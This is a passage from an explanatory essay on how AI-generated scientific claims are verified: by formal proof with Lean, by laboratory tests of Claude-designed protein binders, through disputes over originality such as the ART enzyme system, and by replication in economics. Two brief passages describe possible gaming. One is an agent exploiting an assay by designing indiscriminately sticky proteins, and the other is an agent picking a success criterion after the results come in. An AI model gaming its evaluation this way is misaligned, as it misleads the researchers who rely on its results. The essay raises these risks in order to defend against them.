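In March 2026 the same team extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical quantum particles of gravity. They gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked it for the corresponding amplitudes. According to OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), the model solved the problem using the directed matrix-tree theorem, a result from graph theory, and wrote a good first draft of the paper. The team spent much of the time between the two papers confirming derivations, checking consistency and writing up.

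*Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula in two ways. The first solves a recursion that is equivalent to adding up diagrams. For five gravitons, the recursion produces 44 terms in general, but in a restricted kind of decay these simplify to a product of three short factors. The second derivation starts from the three-graviton amplitude and uses a symmetry of gravity to add gravitons one at a time. It assumes that the amplitude varies smoothly within a certain region and that an identity known to hold for other graviton amplitudes also holds for single-minus ones.

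The second derivation would have been weak evidence by itself, since either assumption could have been false. Its agreement with the first supports both assumptions, at least for the decay. Comparing the two derivations would also have exposed an algebra mistake in either one. But both start from the same three-graviton amplitude and the same theory of gravity, so both would be wrong if that theory is wrong about nature.

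Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, called the gluon paper "a template for validating LLM-driven insights". It is a good template for problems with an exact recursion and half a dozen known constraints. Most sciences lack anything similar, and some researchers are trying to use a proof assistant instead.

### Lean with assumptions that a person approves

In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (November 2026), Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov proposed dividing the work between an AI agent, Lean and a person. The agent turns a scientific question into a mathematical model and lists every assumption the model needs. It then derives an answer, and Lean checks the derivation. The person needs to read only the assumptions and the conclusion, and sends them back if they are unreasonable.

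This approach was tried on four small problems with two agents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The agents had to predict the colour of the next ball drawn from a box, estimate the number of fish in a lake, decide when to salt a pot of water so that it boils soonest, and work out how long a cup of coffee takes to cool from 90 °C to 60 °C. The complete proofs ran from 115 to 428 lines, and a person had to read between 16 and 97 of those lines. One of the lake proofs took six rounds of review.

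Medvedev and colleagues count all eight answers as correct, but the agents' main estimates for the coffee problem were about 22 minutes and 30 to 32 minutes. Claude assumed that the mug stores no heat, while GPT accounted for the heat it stores. Both agents also gave wider ranges, which overlap. Neither estimate comes from timing a real cup.

The coffee problem makes it easy to see how a false assumption gets through. In both models, the cooling time is

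(1/k) × ln((90 − R) ÷ (60 − R))

where R is the temperature of the surroundings and k measures how quickly the cup loses heat. Claude assumed that R was 20 °C. If the cup is actually outdoors at 0 °C, the same k gives 16 minutes instead of 22. Lean would accept both derivations, because it is true that coffee obeying this formula takes 22 minutes at 20 °C and also true that it takes 16 minutes at 0 °C. Someone has to look at a thermometer to find out which one applies.

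In the lake problem, the answer depended heavily on one assumption, how easily the fish could be detected. Claude's proof put the expected number of fish between 5,870 and 5,880. The range became 2,830 to 2,840 when Claude assumed that the fish were easier to detect, and 17,000 to 17,100 when it assumed that they were harder to detect. Someone who saw only one of these narrow ranges could easily think that Claude knew the number of fish to within a hundred.

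Assumptions can also contradict each other even when each is acceptable on its own, and a person who approves them separately may not notice. This is worse than a single false assumption because any conclusion follows from a contradiction in standard logic, so Lean would accept a proof of any claim the agent made.

Medvedev and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit. Scientists usually reason from observations to a general theory, and no amount of data logically proves a theory. Lean can check such an argument only after someone assumes a model of how likely each observation is, and that model is often what scientists disagree about. Their method still reduces what a person must read and puts in writing assumptions that ordinary papers often leave out. But it works only if the reader can read Lean and tell a good assumption from a bad one.

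### Laws from data and background theory

Two older systems check a proposed law against both measurements and theory. Cornelio and colleagues, some of whom helped build the systems, describe both. One, AI-Descartes, first searches for formulas that fit the data, then uses a theorem prover to measure how far each formula's predictions are from those of a law that follows from the background theory. This removes formulas that fit the data by chance but conflict with known physics.

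AI-Hilbert uses the theory from the start. It writes the axioms as polynomial equations and looks for a law that fits the data and that it can build by multiplying and adding the axioms. The multipliers then serve as a certificate that anyone can check. Suppose the axioms are p = mv (momentum is mass times velocity) and 2E = mv² (which defines kinetic energy), and suppose nobody can measure v. The law p² = 2mE follows, and its certificate is

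2mE − p² = m × (2E − mv²) − (p + mv) × (p − mv)

The axioms set the brackets (2E − mv²) and (p − mv) to zero, so the left side is also zero. A reader can confirm in a minute that the two sides are equal by multiplying out the right side.

If someone had entered the second axiom incorrectly as E = mv², the system could have produced an equally valid certificate for p² = mE. Data would reveal this mistake. An object with a mass of 2 kg moving at 3 m/s has a momentum of 6 kg·m/s and a kinetic energy of 9 J, so p² is 36 while mE is only 18. When the theory is incomplete or contradicts itself, AI-Hilbert returns a law that follows only approximately from the theory, along with a measure of the gap. AI-Descartes can also compare rival sets of axioms and choose the one that agrees best with the data, which tests the premises themselves.

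Both systems need someone to write the background theory in formal language. Cornelio and colleagues say the systems apply only to particular kinds of problem in the physical sciences, and AI-Hilbert can find only laws made of polynomials or ratios of polynomials. Theories in biology and chemistry are usually less formal and depend more on context, so they give such a system much less to derive from.

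### Simulation as a check on discoveries

Most experimental claims in physics don't come with a derivation. For example, physicists infer a Higgs boson from a statistical excess in their detectors because they can't see it directly. They increasingly use machine learning to select, simulate and interpret the data. VERaiPHY, a series of review articles, sets standards for checking this use of machine learning. In one of the articles, *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) write that physics analyses have no equivalent of Lean because their correctness is "probabilistic, domain-specific, and often only assessable in hindsight".

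How strict the checks need to be depends on what the model does. A model that picks out 60% of the interesting collisions instead of 80% wastes data, but the final claim is still valid if physicists know the figure is 60%. If a model estimates how many events to expect without a new particle, an error could produce a false discovery. Grosso and colleagues therefore want physicists to correct such a model against independent data and carry the remaining uncertainty through to the final result.

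They also want AI agents to tune their analyses only on simulated data and use the real data once, for the final test. This protects the test from p-hacking.

Simulations are useful for testing whether a model's uncertainties are *calibrated*, because the physicists who run them know the true values. If a model gives a range with 68% confidence for each measurement, about 68% of the ranges should contain the true value. Researchers can check this by simulating thousands of experiments and counting the ranges that do.

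But the count holds for the real detector only if the simulation resembles it. Suppose a particle has a mass of 100 units, and a model measures it with an uncertainty of 1 unit that is perfectly calibrated in simulation. If the real detector reads 2% too high, the measurements centre on 102, and only 16% of the ranges contain the true mass. With four times as much data, the uncertainty falls to 0.5 units but the measurements still centre on 102, so only about one range in 700 contains the true mass. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) warn in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that most methods for estimating uncertainty are calibrated only when new data resemble the training data. When they don't, only some methods report more uncertainty.

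A model can also learn the simulation's flaws. If simulated background events differ from real ones in some small detail, the model may use that detail to tell signal from background. It then does very well in every test on simulated data but fails unpredictably on real data. Grosso and colleagues consider this particularly dangerous because standard checks may not catch it. Testing with a second simulator helps only if it doesn't have the same flaw, and a model that gives the same answer with both can still be wrong if real events differ from both simulations.

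Researchers can sometimes detect a mismatch by comparing simulated and real data, but they have to compare the right features. *A Hierarchical Validity-Audit Framework for Neural Mass Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) tested this with models of brain activity. The researchers introduced a mismatch that affected the full signal but not the summary statistics computed from it. A check on the full signal detected the mismatch every time, while a check on the summary statistics flagged a problem no more often than when there was no mismatch.

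Sometimes no available simulation matches the data, whatever its settings. *Many Wrongs Make a Right* (2026) combines several flawed simulations into a more flexible model that can fit the data better than any one of them. In its case studies, however, the researchers made the flawed simulations by distorting the data they were trying to match, so these studies don't show whether the method works on unintended flaws.

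Physicists can correct a simulation where they already have good measurements, but the simulation would by definition leave out a new particle or force. Grosso and colleagues admit that no one can fully validate a method on situations no one has yet observed, which is where new discoveries would be.

The gluon formula doesn't have this problem because it isn't a new claim about nature. If an experiment showed that real gluons don't obey Yang–Mills theory, the formula would still follow from the theory and pass every check in the table. Physicists trust the theory because its other predictions have matched collider measurements, and no derivation could have established that match.

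## Experimental test

Experiments gave physicists their reasons to trust Yang–Mills theory, and they are the most direct way to check an AI's claim about the world. The people who run the test need to understand what the AI predicts, but they don't have to trust it or follow its reasoning.

### Testing a prediction without following the reasoning

Suppose an AI designs a protein and predicts that it will stick to a molecule found on cancer cells. To test this, a laboratory needs only the protein's sequence of amino acids. Before making the protein, the researchers settle on the exact prediction, including how strong a signal will count as success, so that nobody can reinterpret a failure afterwards. Then they make the protein and measure whether it sticks.

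A signal could have other causes, since the protein might stick to the sensor or to almost anything. Researchers use *controls* to rule this out. A run without the target molecule should give no signal, and if it does, something else is producing it. A run with a protein already known to stick to the target should give a signal, and if it doesn't, the equipment has failed and the test can't be used to judge the AI's design. It also helps if the people taking the measurements don't know where each design came from, since their hopes could affect how they judge borderline cases.

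An AI can write a convincing paper claiming that a protein binds to its target when it doesn't, and a reviewer may believe it. The paper's persuasiveness doesn't affect the result of a binding measurement.

A correct prediction can come from a wrong theory. In the 1850s and 1860s London built new sewers largely to get rid of foul smells, which many officials thought caused cholera. Deaths fell because the sewers also kept waste out of the drinking water. Anyone who tested the prediction that sewers would reduce cholera would have confirmed it, and might have become more convinced that smells caused the disease. To test the explanation, they would have needed a case where the two theories predicted different outcomes, such as a district with clean air and dirty water. An AI's explanation needs to be tested the same way, and someone has to understand it well enough to find such a case.

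### Protein binders

Protein design is the clearest example so far of using experiments to check an AI's work. A *binder* is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, and many modern drugs work by binding. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a campaign in which two models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, designed small binders from scratch. Claude chose where on each target to attach, ran existing specialist programs that generate and fold proteins, and picked 30 designs per target in each setup. People approved access requests and kept the computers running, but gave no scientific guidance after the initial prompt of about 30,000 tokens.

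Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (26.8%) bound their targets, compared with a usual rate of 10% to 15%. Fourteen of the 15 targets had at least one design that bound.

| Setup | Time allowed | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 48 hours | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 48 hours | 26.7% |
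| Mythos Preview, a separate session for each target | 24 hours per target | 35.1% |

By its own account, Adaptyv turned each sequence into DNA, then added the machinery that cells use to build proteins, without the cells themselves. About 95% of the designs produced a protein. The firm measured binding by surface plasmon resonance, in which one protein sits on a chip, a solution of the other flows past, and reflected light shows how much has stuck. It tested each design at five concentrations of the target, in duplicate, without knowing which Claude model had made which design.

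The result is a number called K_D, the concentration at which half of the binder molecules are occupied. At a target concentration C:

share of binder occupied = C ÷ (C + K_D)

A lower K_D means a stronger binder. For RBX1, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction, the best design in an earlier competition had a K_D of 25.7 nanomolar, and Claude's best had a K_D of 3.9 nanomolar. At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, the target would occupy 28% of the earlier binder and 72% of Claude's. Measuring at several concentrations also helps expose false signals, because real binding plateaus as the binder fills up, whereas indiscriminate sticking often doesn't.

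Anthropic left a sixteenth target, a mature form of the protein GDF-8, out of the results because its molecules clumped together and stuck to things indiscriminately. This was reasonable, since a signal from such a target could not show whether Claude's designs had worked. Claude failed on maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface with little to hold on to. None of the 90 designs for this target had confirmed binding. One gave a weak but repeatable signal, but it is not counted in the total of 354.

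So many designs bound that the main result doesn't depend on a perfect assay. Even if the assay wrongly passed one non-binder in 50, these errors would account for at most 26 of the 354 hits, or about 7%. In a campaign where only 10% of the designs bound, the same error rate could account for up to a fifth of the hits. Anthropic plans further measurements to confirm the hit rates and binding strengths. It also chose the targets and reported the results, and Adaptyv sells this kind of test to people who design proteins with AI. A sceptic has to trust the firms' measurements, but not Claude, and can check those measurements by ordering the same sequences from another laboratory, because Anthropic has released them with the data.

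The claim that Claude matches or beats human experts is less secure. On RBX1, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs bound when it worked on that target alone, compared with 3.7% in the competition. Adaptyv made the comparison fairer by counting only competition entries that were the same kind of small, newly designed protein. But in that setup Claude had up to 2,500 hours on powerful GPUs for each target, and it could read about earlier attempts at most of the targets. Human teams with the same computing budget, tools and papers might have done better than the competition entrants. Claude also failed to beat the winner of Adaptyv's competition on a Nipah virus protein. A fair comparison would need people and AI to design binders at the same time under the same conditions.

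Testers can confirm that a protein design binds its target without knowing why the model that designed it succeeded. For example, several expert groups have struggled to design binders for TNFα, a protein that triggers inflammation. Mythos Preview also failed, but Opus 4.8, a less capable model overall, succeeded, and some of its designs bound the human, monkey and mouse versions of the protein. Anthropic doesn't know why the weaker model did better.

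Designers can score proteins on a computer before making any, and Claude did so to choose its 30 candidates. But even with its best setup, about two-thirds of the designs that passed this screening failed in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* says that computer-only tests of protein models often have limited value, because it is unclear whether models with better scores are more useful in practice.

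### From binding to medicine

A protein that binds its target may still do nothing useful. It might attach to a part of a receptor that plays no role in disease, or attach firmly without blocking anything. Biologists therefore have to test a protein's function separately from its binding. For example, Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* reports that Doudna's team used its platform to design a new gene-editing enzyme and showed that the enzyme could both bind DNA and cut it.

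Adaptyv describes the process of turning a design into a drug as a series of increasingly hard questions. After showing that a protein binds its target, researchers ask whether a factory could make it reliably and whether it stays stable. They then test whether it has the intended effect in living cells, whether that effect holds in small lab-grown tissues that resemble human organs, and finally whether it is safe and effective in animals and patients. Claude's designs have passed only the first tests. A binder could fail any of the later ones, for instance by also sticking to healthy tissue.

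Anthropic describes binding as just the first step towards a drug and adds that small binders of this kind are not a standard type of medicine. The claim that Claude designed 354 binders is therefore well supported, but calling them drug candidates based on the same measurements would be a large exaggeration.

### Liver drugs and stolen tails

The two Co-Scientist results described earlier, on liver scarring and drug-resistant bacteria, also depended on experiments. In the liver study, two of the three drugs the agent chose worked, and neither of the two Gary Peltz chose did. Google DeepMind adds that the agent's two successful drugs promoted the regrowth of liver cells. This is good evidence that the drugs have an effect in a dish, but weak evidence that the agent chooses better than Peltz. If the five drugs had been assigned at random, three to the agent and two to Peltz, the agent would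 have received both successful ones 30% of the time.

The idea may also not have been new. When New Scientist covered the work in 2025, Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics objected that the drugs the agent chose were already well known to act against scarring. If so, the experiment confirmed a sensible choice from the literature. An agent that makes such choices could still save a laboratory time, since Peltz had read the same literature and picked worse drugs.

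The bacteria case has a similar problem. José Penadés's team had not published its finding about the viral tails, but it had published much of the background. A 2023 paper from the group stated the central idea in its title, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*. New Scientist reported that Co-Scientist received this paper as part of its input. At the time, the researchers thought the genetic elements that carry drug resistance could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. They later discovered that the elements could also use tails from outside the cell, which explained how the elements reached so many species.

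The agent therefore had to take one further step from a published result, not find the whole mechanism. That step was still valuable, because the experts had taken years to make it. They may have been slower partly because they believed in a restriction that turned out to be false. The laboratory work supports the mechanism equally strongly however original the agent's contribution was, so judging that originality requires looking at the agent's inputs.

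### An enzyme system with no known function

A dispute over originality also followed Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), which announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. The system comes from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic called the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

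*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic asked agents running Claude Mythos 5 to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new reverse transcriptase systems. For each task, one agent planned and did the work, and a second reviewed it. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, the agents collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

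An agent found ART during a side investigation, while reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme. It noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before writing this up, it worked out how many copies there were and checked whether they matched any known system or appeared in earlier papers. The array contains 3 to 21 copies of a unit about 200 DNA letters long, with a partner gene nearby. The layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system in which an array stores the guides that direct a cutting enzyme, but ART has none of the *cas* genes that accompany a CRISPR array.

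Human scientists then did the laboratory work and found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. They also looked at others' published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. Constantin reports that 15 minutes into an infection, up to 8% of that phage's RNA came from the array. A phage is unlikely to make that much RNA from the array by accident, so the array probably has a use.

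The experiments did not reveal what function ART serves. The scientists have not shown that the reverse transcriptase is active, or that it works on the RNAs from the array. To find the function, biologists would normally disable the enzyme or delete the array and see what the phage can no longer do. Even then, the effect might appear only in the right host under the right conditions. When Anthropic updated its post in late October, it still described the function as unknown. ART resembles CRISPR in layout, but no test has shown that it edits genes.

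Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team found the system first. He told the New York Times that he had come across the enzymes in 2022, in unusually large phages, and that his team had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team called the enzymes "jumbotrons" but had not published anything about them. The team had also used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what they shared. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) collects the main statements on both sides.

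Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biologists had no access to them. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and says he can't show that it did. He thinks it more plausible that the search drew on more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies.

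Anthropic could be the first to publish even if Mestre saw the repeats first, so the two sides disagree less than it may seem. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that many researchers know about these systems. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. It claims only that Claude appears to have been the first to notice the array and the partner protein.

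Whether Claude found the array unaided is harder to settle. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point to session transcripts in which the agent examined the DNA directly, and to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence makes an unaided discovery believable, because long repeats are fairly easy to see once someone looks at the sequence. But something in the training data could still have led the agent to look there. Yoon and colleagues report that the search ran without human intervention, but that they directed the later analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code.

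Outsiders can't see Mestre's drafts or Claude's training data, but a simple test might help a little. Someone with access to the version of Mythos 5 that ran the search could ask it, without internet access, what "jumbotrons" are in phage biology. The nickname was unpublished, so a description of the right enzymes would strongly suggest that private material had reached the model. A failure to describe them would weaken the suspicion but not rule it out, because models often can't reproduce things they were trained on.

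Other biologists cared more about whether the find matters. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post in which one of them argued that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the discovery lies in working out what it does. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, was more positive, calling the work "genuinely intriguing". Both reactions fit the evidence. Researchers first reported CRISPR's repeats in 1987 but did not show experimentally that they protect bacteria from viruses until 2007, and most strange repeats have not become the basis of a gene-editing tool.

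An experiment on the array can show that it produces RNA, but not who saw it first or how much it will matter. Its novelty depends on what other people already knew, including unpublished work, and its importance depends partly on experiments that nobody has done yet. An AI company can therefore announce a "discovery" backed by sound measurements while the most interesting parts of the claim, novelty and importance, are still unsettled.

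### Reading the instrument

An experiment is also a less independent test when an AI interprets the measurements. Chemists saw this with the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported in Nature that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Robots mixed and heated powders, then measured the products by X-ray diffraction, which produces a pattern that depends on how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. Software compared each pattern with the one expected from the target compound to determine whether the synthesis had worked.

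Within days, the chemist Robert Palgrave of University College London and others questioned the identifications. In 2024, Leeman and colleagues reviewed each product in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the A-Lab had found no new materials. Some of the automated fits to the X-ray patterns were poor. The computer predictions also assumed that each metal in a compound had its own fixed positions in the crystal, but two metals can share positions at random. The mixed version gives a very similar X-ray pattern and was often a known compound. Leeman and colleagues thought this error likely for two-thirds of the compounds that the A-Lab had counted as successes.

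Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, responded that a human could have analysed the patterns better, and that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots made the powders and the X-ray machine recorded their patterns, but the dispute was over what the patterns meant. Both the predictions and the software that checked them left out disorder, so the check could not catch the mistake, and running the machine again would have given the same wrong answer.

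Current models interpret instrument data better, and they sometimes catch their own errors. In its August 2026 post, Anthropic also describes giving Claude Opus 5 the raw files from a contract laboratory's analysis of a drug-like compound. One technique, NMR, produces a peak for each group of hydrogen atoms. Claude said that four broad peaks probably came from hydrogens attached to nitrogen or oxygen, and proposed adding heavy water, which should make such peaks shrink or vanish. The laboratory had already run this test independently. Claude first reported that all four peaks had disappeared, but then checked the data, found that only two had, and corrected the statement.

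The other technique measured purity, and its files were in an undocumented format. Before analysing them, Claude confirmed that it had decoded them correctly by reproducing the totals the instrument had recorded for all 2,664 scans. It then calculated a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. These checks are more convincing than Claude's confidence would be because Claude did not produce the totals or the laboratory's analysis. However, the example covers one routine sample with a known answer, while the A-Lab's trouble came from supposedly new compounds, which had no known answer.

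### Waiting times, costs and automated laboratories

Claude took one or two days to design binders that might once have taken a specialist weeks or months per target, but laboratory tests still take weeks. If testing takes three weeks and design takes two days, the full cycle takes 23 days, and making design a hundred times faster would shorten it only to about 21. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) attributed AI's slower progress in biology than in mathematics or physics to this dependence on laboratory work.

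Much of the delay comes from queues. A routine NMR measurement takes two or three minutes, and Claude processed the data in 23 minutes. The contract laboratory finished its report on the same sample four days after the first measurement, mainly because its chemists handle molecules one at a time and have other work to do. Better scheduling and automatic analysis could remove most of that wait, but they can't shorten a test of whether a drug prevents liver failure over ten years.

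Costs also rise steeply as the question gets closer to what people care about. Adaptyv estimates that anyone can now run a round of binder design and testing in a few weeks for a couple of thousand dollars, including AI, computing and laboratory fees. Developing a complete drug takes many years and billions of dollars. Researchers also learn less from these tests than they would from a proof checker. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative. A cell experiment may fail because the hypothesis was wrong, the dose was too low or the cells were unhealthy.

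Governments and companies are building more capacity to run experiments. In its July 2026 essay, Google DeepMind lists $100 million from the US National Science Foundation for a network of automated facilities, and notes that the UK already has an £81 million Materials Innovation Factory. The US government's Genesis Mission will connect the Department of Energy's national laboratories with universities and AI companies. Google DeepMind has its own laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and also pays independent scientists to test hypotheses that its agents propose. The company suggests that governments let researchers book time in shared automated laboratories, as they already do with large scientific instruments.

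Robots don't yet do all experimental testing. Human scientists perform every experiment in the biology laboratory that Anthropic has run since spring 2026. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude may one day operate the equipment.

Researchers can also stretch a budget by running fewer or cheaper experiments. An agent can choose the experiments likely to be most informative, which leaves each test as strong as before. It can also use a cheap measurement to predict the result of an expensive one, and run the expensive one only when the prediction is uncertain. Some of the results are then predictions, which are only as good as the model's uncertainty estimates, so the report needs to label which numbers were measured.

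Adaptyv's next goal is to let agents learn from each round of tests and design the next one. Claude never saw the results in the August campaign, so it could not learn the assay's weaknesses, but an agent that works through many rounds could. If the assay rewards any strong signal, the agent could score well by designing proteins that stick to everything. Laboratories can prevent this by testing each design against unrelated proteins as well as its target, and by confirming the winners with a different kind of measurement that was not part of the agent's feedback, though both steps make each round more expensive.

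## Replication and reanalysis

Economists can't test many of their claims by experiment. For example, no government will set its debt at random so that economists can measure the effect on growth. People who doubt such a claim have to recheck the original work or find new data. AI agents can now do much of the rechecking in minutes. Whether that helps depends on which errors each kind of check can find.

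### One claim, three checks

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by 0.1% a year on average since 1946, while those with less debt had grown by about 3% to 4%. Politicians used the figure to argue for spending cuts. Three years later Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin of the University of Massachusetts Amherst obtained the spreadsheet behind it and found mistakes. Brodeur and Barbarioli cite the case in *The Replication Engine* as an example of how spreadsheet errors can mislead policy.

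A reproduction in the strict sense would have meant recalculating the spreadsheet, which would have given −0.1% again. That would rule out an invented or mistyped figure in the paper, but not a mistake in the calculation. Here, the formula for the average stopped five rows too early and left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Herndon and his colleagues noticed because they read the formula. Someone who had rebuilt the calculation from the data would also have noticed, because the two averages would have differed. Although the error is famous, restoring the missing countries raises the average by only about 0.3 percentage points.

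More importantly, a robustness check shows how much the claim depends on the way countries are weighted. Reinhart and Rogoff gave each country equal weight, however long its debt had been high. New Zealand entered the average with a single year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, and that year counted as much as 19 years of British growth at 2.4%. Herndon and his colleagues counted each year equally, restored the missing countries and added some early years that the original had left out. Average growth at high debt became 2.2%. That was still one percentage point lower than growth in countries with debt between 60% and 90% of GDP, but not a collapse. Reinhart and Rogoff defended their weighting, and a sensible analyst could choose either method.

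To replicate the finding, an economist would look at other countries or later years. If high-debt countries grew more slowly there too, the pattern would probably not be a fluke of the original 20 economies. Debt might still not be the cause, because slow growth can also raise the debt ratio. If a country has a debt of 85 and a GDP of 100, a recession that cuts GDP by 6% raises its debt ratio from 85% to just over 90% without any new borrowing, and the country joins the high-debt group during the recession. New data would contain the same effect, so a claim can pass all three checks and still be wrong about the cause.

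### When history happened only once

Nobody can rerun the years since 1946 with different levels of debt, and economists have already searched the records of those years many times. Shin warns in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) that AI agents add to the problem by making such searches fast and easy.

A researcher or an AI scientist can preregister a test now and run it when new data arrive, so that nobody can have searched the data for patterns beforehand. Future data are especially useful for testing an AI's theories because they can't have been in its training data. By contrast, a theory that an AI proposes today may fit the 2008 financial crisis partly because its training data described what happened.

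Historical data accumulate slowly. Suppose ten economies have high debt and ten have low debt, and growth in each varies by about 3 percentage points from year to year. Detecting a true difference of one point in average growth with 80% power would take about 14 years of new data, and detecting half a point would take about 56. Both estimates depend on countries having good and bad years independently, which they don't. The euro crisis, for example, hit several high-debt countries at once, so those years contain less evidence than the number of countries suggests.

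Sometimes an economist can learn more by testing what else a claim implies. If high debt slows growth, slow growth should come after the debt rises. In 2013 the economist Arindrajit Dube checked the timing in Herndon's data and found that high debt was more strongly associated with slow growth in the preceding years than in the following ones. His check used existing data to test the causal part of the claim, which recalculating the average could not do.

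Other claims concern events that will never happen again. In 2001 Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argued that good institutions, such as secure property rights, make countries rich. Rich countries can also afford better institutions, so a correlation between the two doesn't show which causes the other. They therefore needed what economists call an *instrument*, something that had affected institutions but had no other link to present income, and chose the death rates of early European settlers. Settlers built institutions for themselves where they survived, while colonial powers set up states to extract wealth where settlers died in large numbers.

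In 2012 David Albouy went back to the sources for the death rates. He found that 36 of the 64 countries had rates borrowed from other countries, and that the result became unreliable when he allowed for problems in the data. Acemoglu and his co-authors disagreed. In *Seeking scientific consensus*, Buchner, Rose and colleagues later asked 352 experts who was right and found no consensus, only a slight tendency to side with Albouy.

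More archival work could replace some of the borrowed death rates, but it would not settle whether settler deaths affect income today only through institutions, as the argument also assumes. That assumption is false if the diseases that killed settlers still make people poorer. Xu and Yang (2026) point out in *Scaling Reproducibility* that the data can't test this assumption directly when a study has one instrument for one cause. An AI that proposed a similar theory would face the same limit, however well it handled the statistics.

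### How often human work holds up

An AI's record is hard to judge without a human record for comparison. The best human record comes from SCORE, a large programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. For *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Each replication team wrote a plan and sent it to reviewers, including an original author if one agreed. The team then registered the plan and either collected new data or found existing data that the original study had not used.

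Of the 274 claims, 151 (55%) replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and had the same pattern as the original. Some papers contributed several claims, and when Tyner and colleagues gave each paper equal weight, the rate was 49%. About 10% of papers had a significant result in the opposite direction, and 40% had no significant result. In economics the rate was 42.5%, but this was based on only 24 papers, and the differences between disciplines could have been due to chance. The final set of papers was not a random sample, because teams could only take on replications they had the money and skills to run.

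These results do not show that half of the claims were false, because the replications could have missed small but real effects. Their median power of 99.6% was the power to detect an effect as large as the original study reported, and the original studies probably exaggerated their effects. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study with 545 participants, the median for the replications, would miss it about 35% of the time.

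### Why the criteria disagree

Statistical significance is only one way to judge a replication. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, which gave success rates from 29% to 75%. The table helps explain this spread by applying seven of the criteria to an invented pair of studies with the median values. The original has 206 participants and a correlation of 0.25, and the replication has 545 participants and a correlation of 0.10.

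| Criterion for success | Invented pair | Papers that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The effect is significant when both studies are pooled | Pass | 75% |
| The new effect is not clearly too small for the original study to have detected | Pass | 69% |
| The new effect is in the range expected from chance variation in both studies | Barely passes | 51% |
| The new effect is significant and in the same direction | Pass | 49% |
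| The new effect is inside the original's 95% confidence interval (0.12 to 0.37) | Fail | 39% |
| The new data favour an effect over no effect by more than ten to one | Fail | 35% |
| The original effect is inside the replication's 95% confidence interval (0.02 to 0.18) | Fail | 29% |

The same two studies pass four criteria and fail three because the criteria measure different things. Pooling gives the highest rate because it counts the original study as evidence for itself, and Tyner and colleagues chose only originals with positive results. The confidence intervals test whether the original got the size of the effect right. A larger sample narrows the replication's interval, so a better replication is more likely to reject a claim that is true but exaggerated. The ten-to-one criterion requires stronger evidence than significance does.

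Which criterion to use for a successful replication depends on the purpose. A biologist deciding whether to look further into a mechanism may only need to know that the effect exists, while a finance minister deciding whether to cut spending needs to know the size of the effect. Someone has to choose the criterion before the results come in, because an AI agent that could choose afterwards would often find at least one that its claim passes.

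### Reanalysis by people

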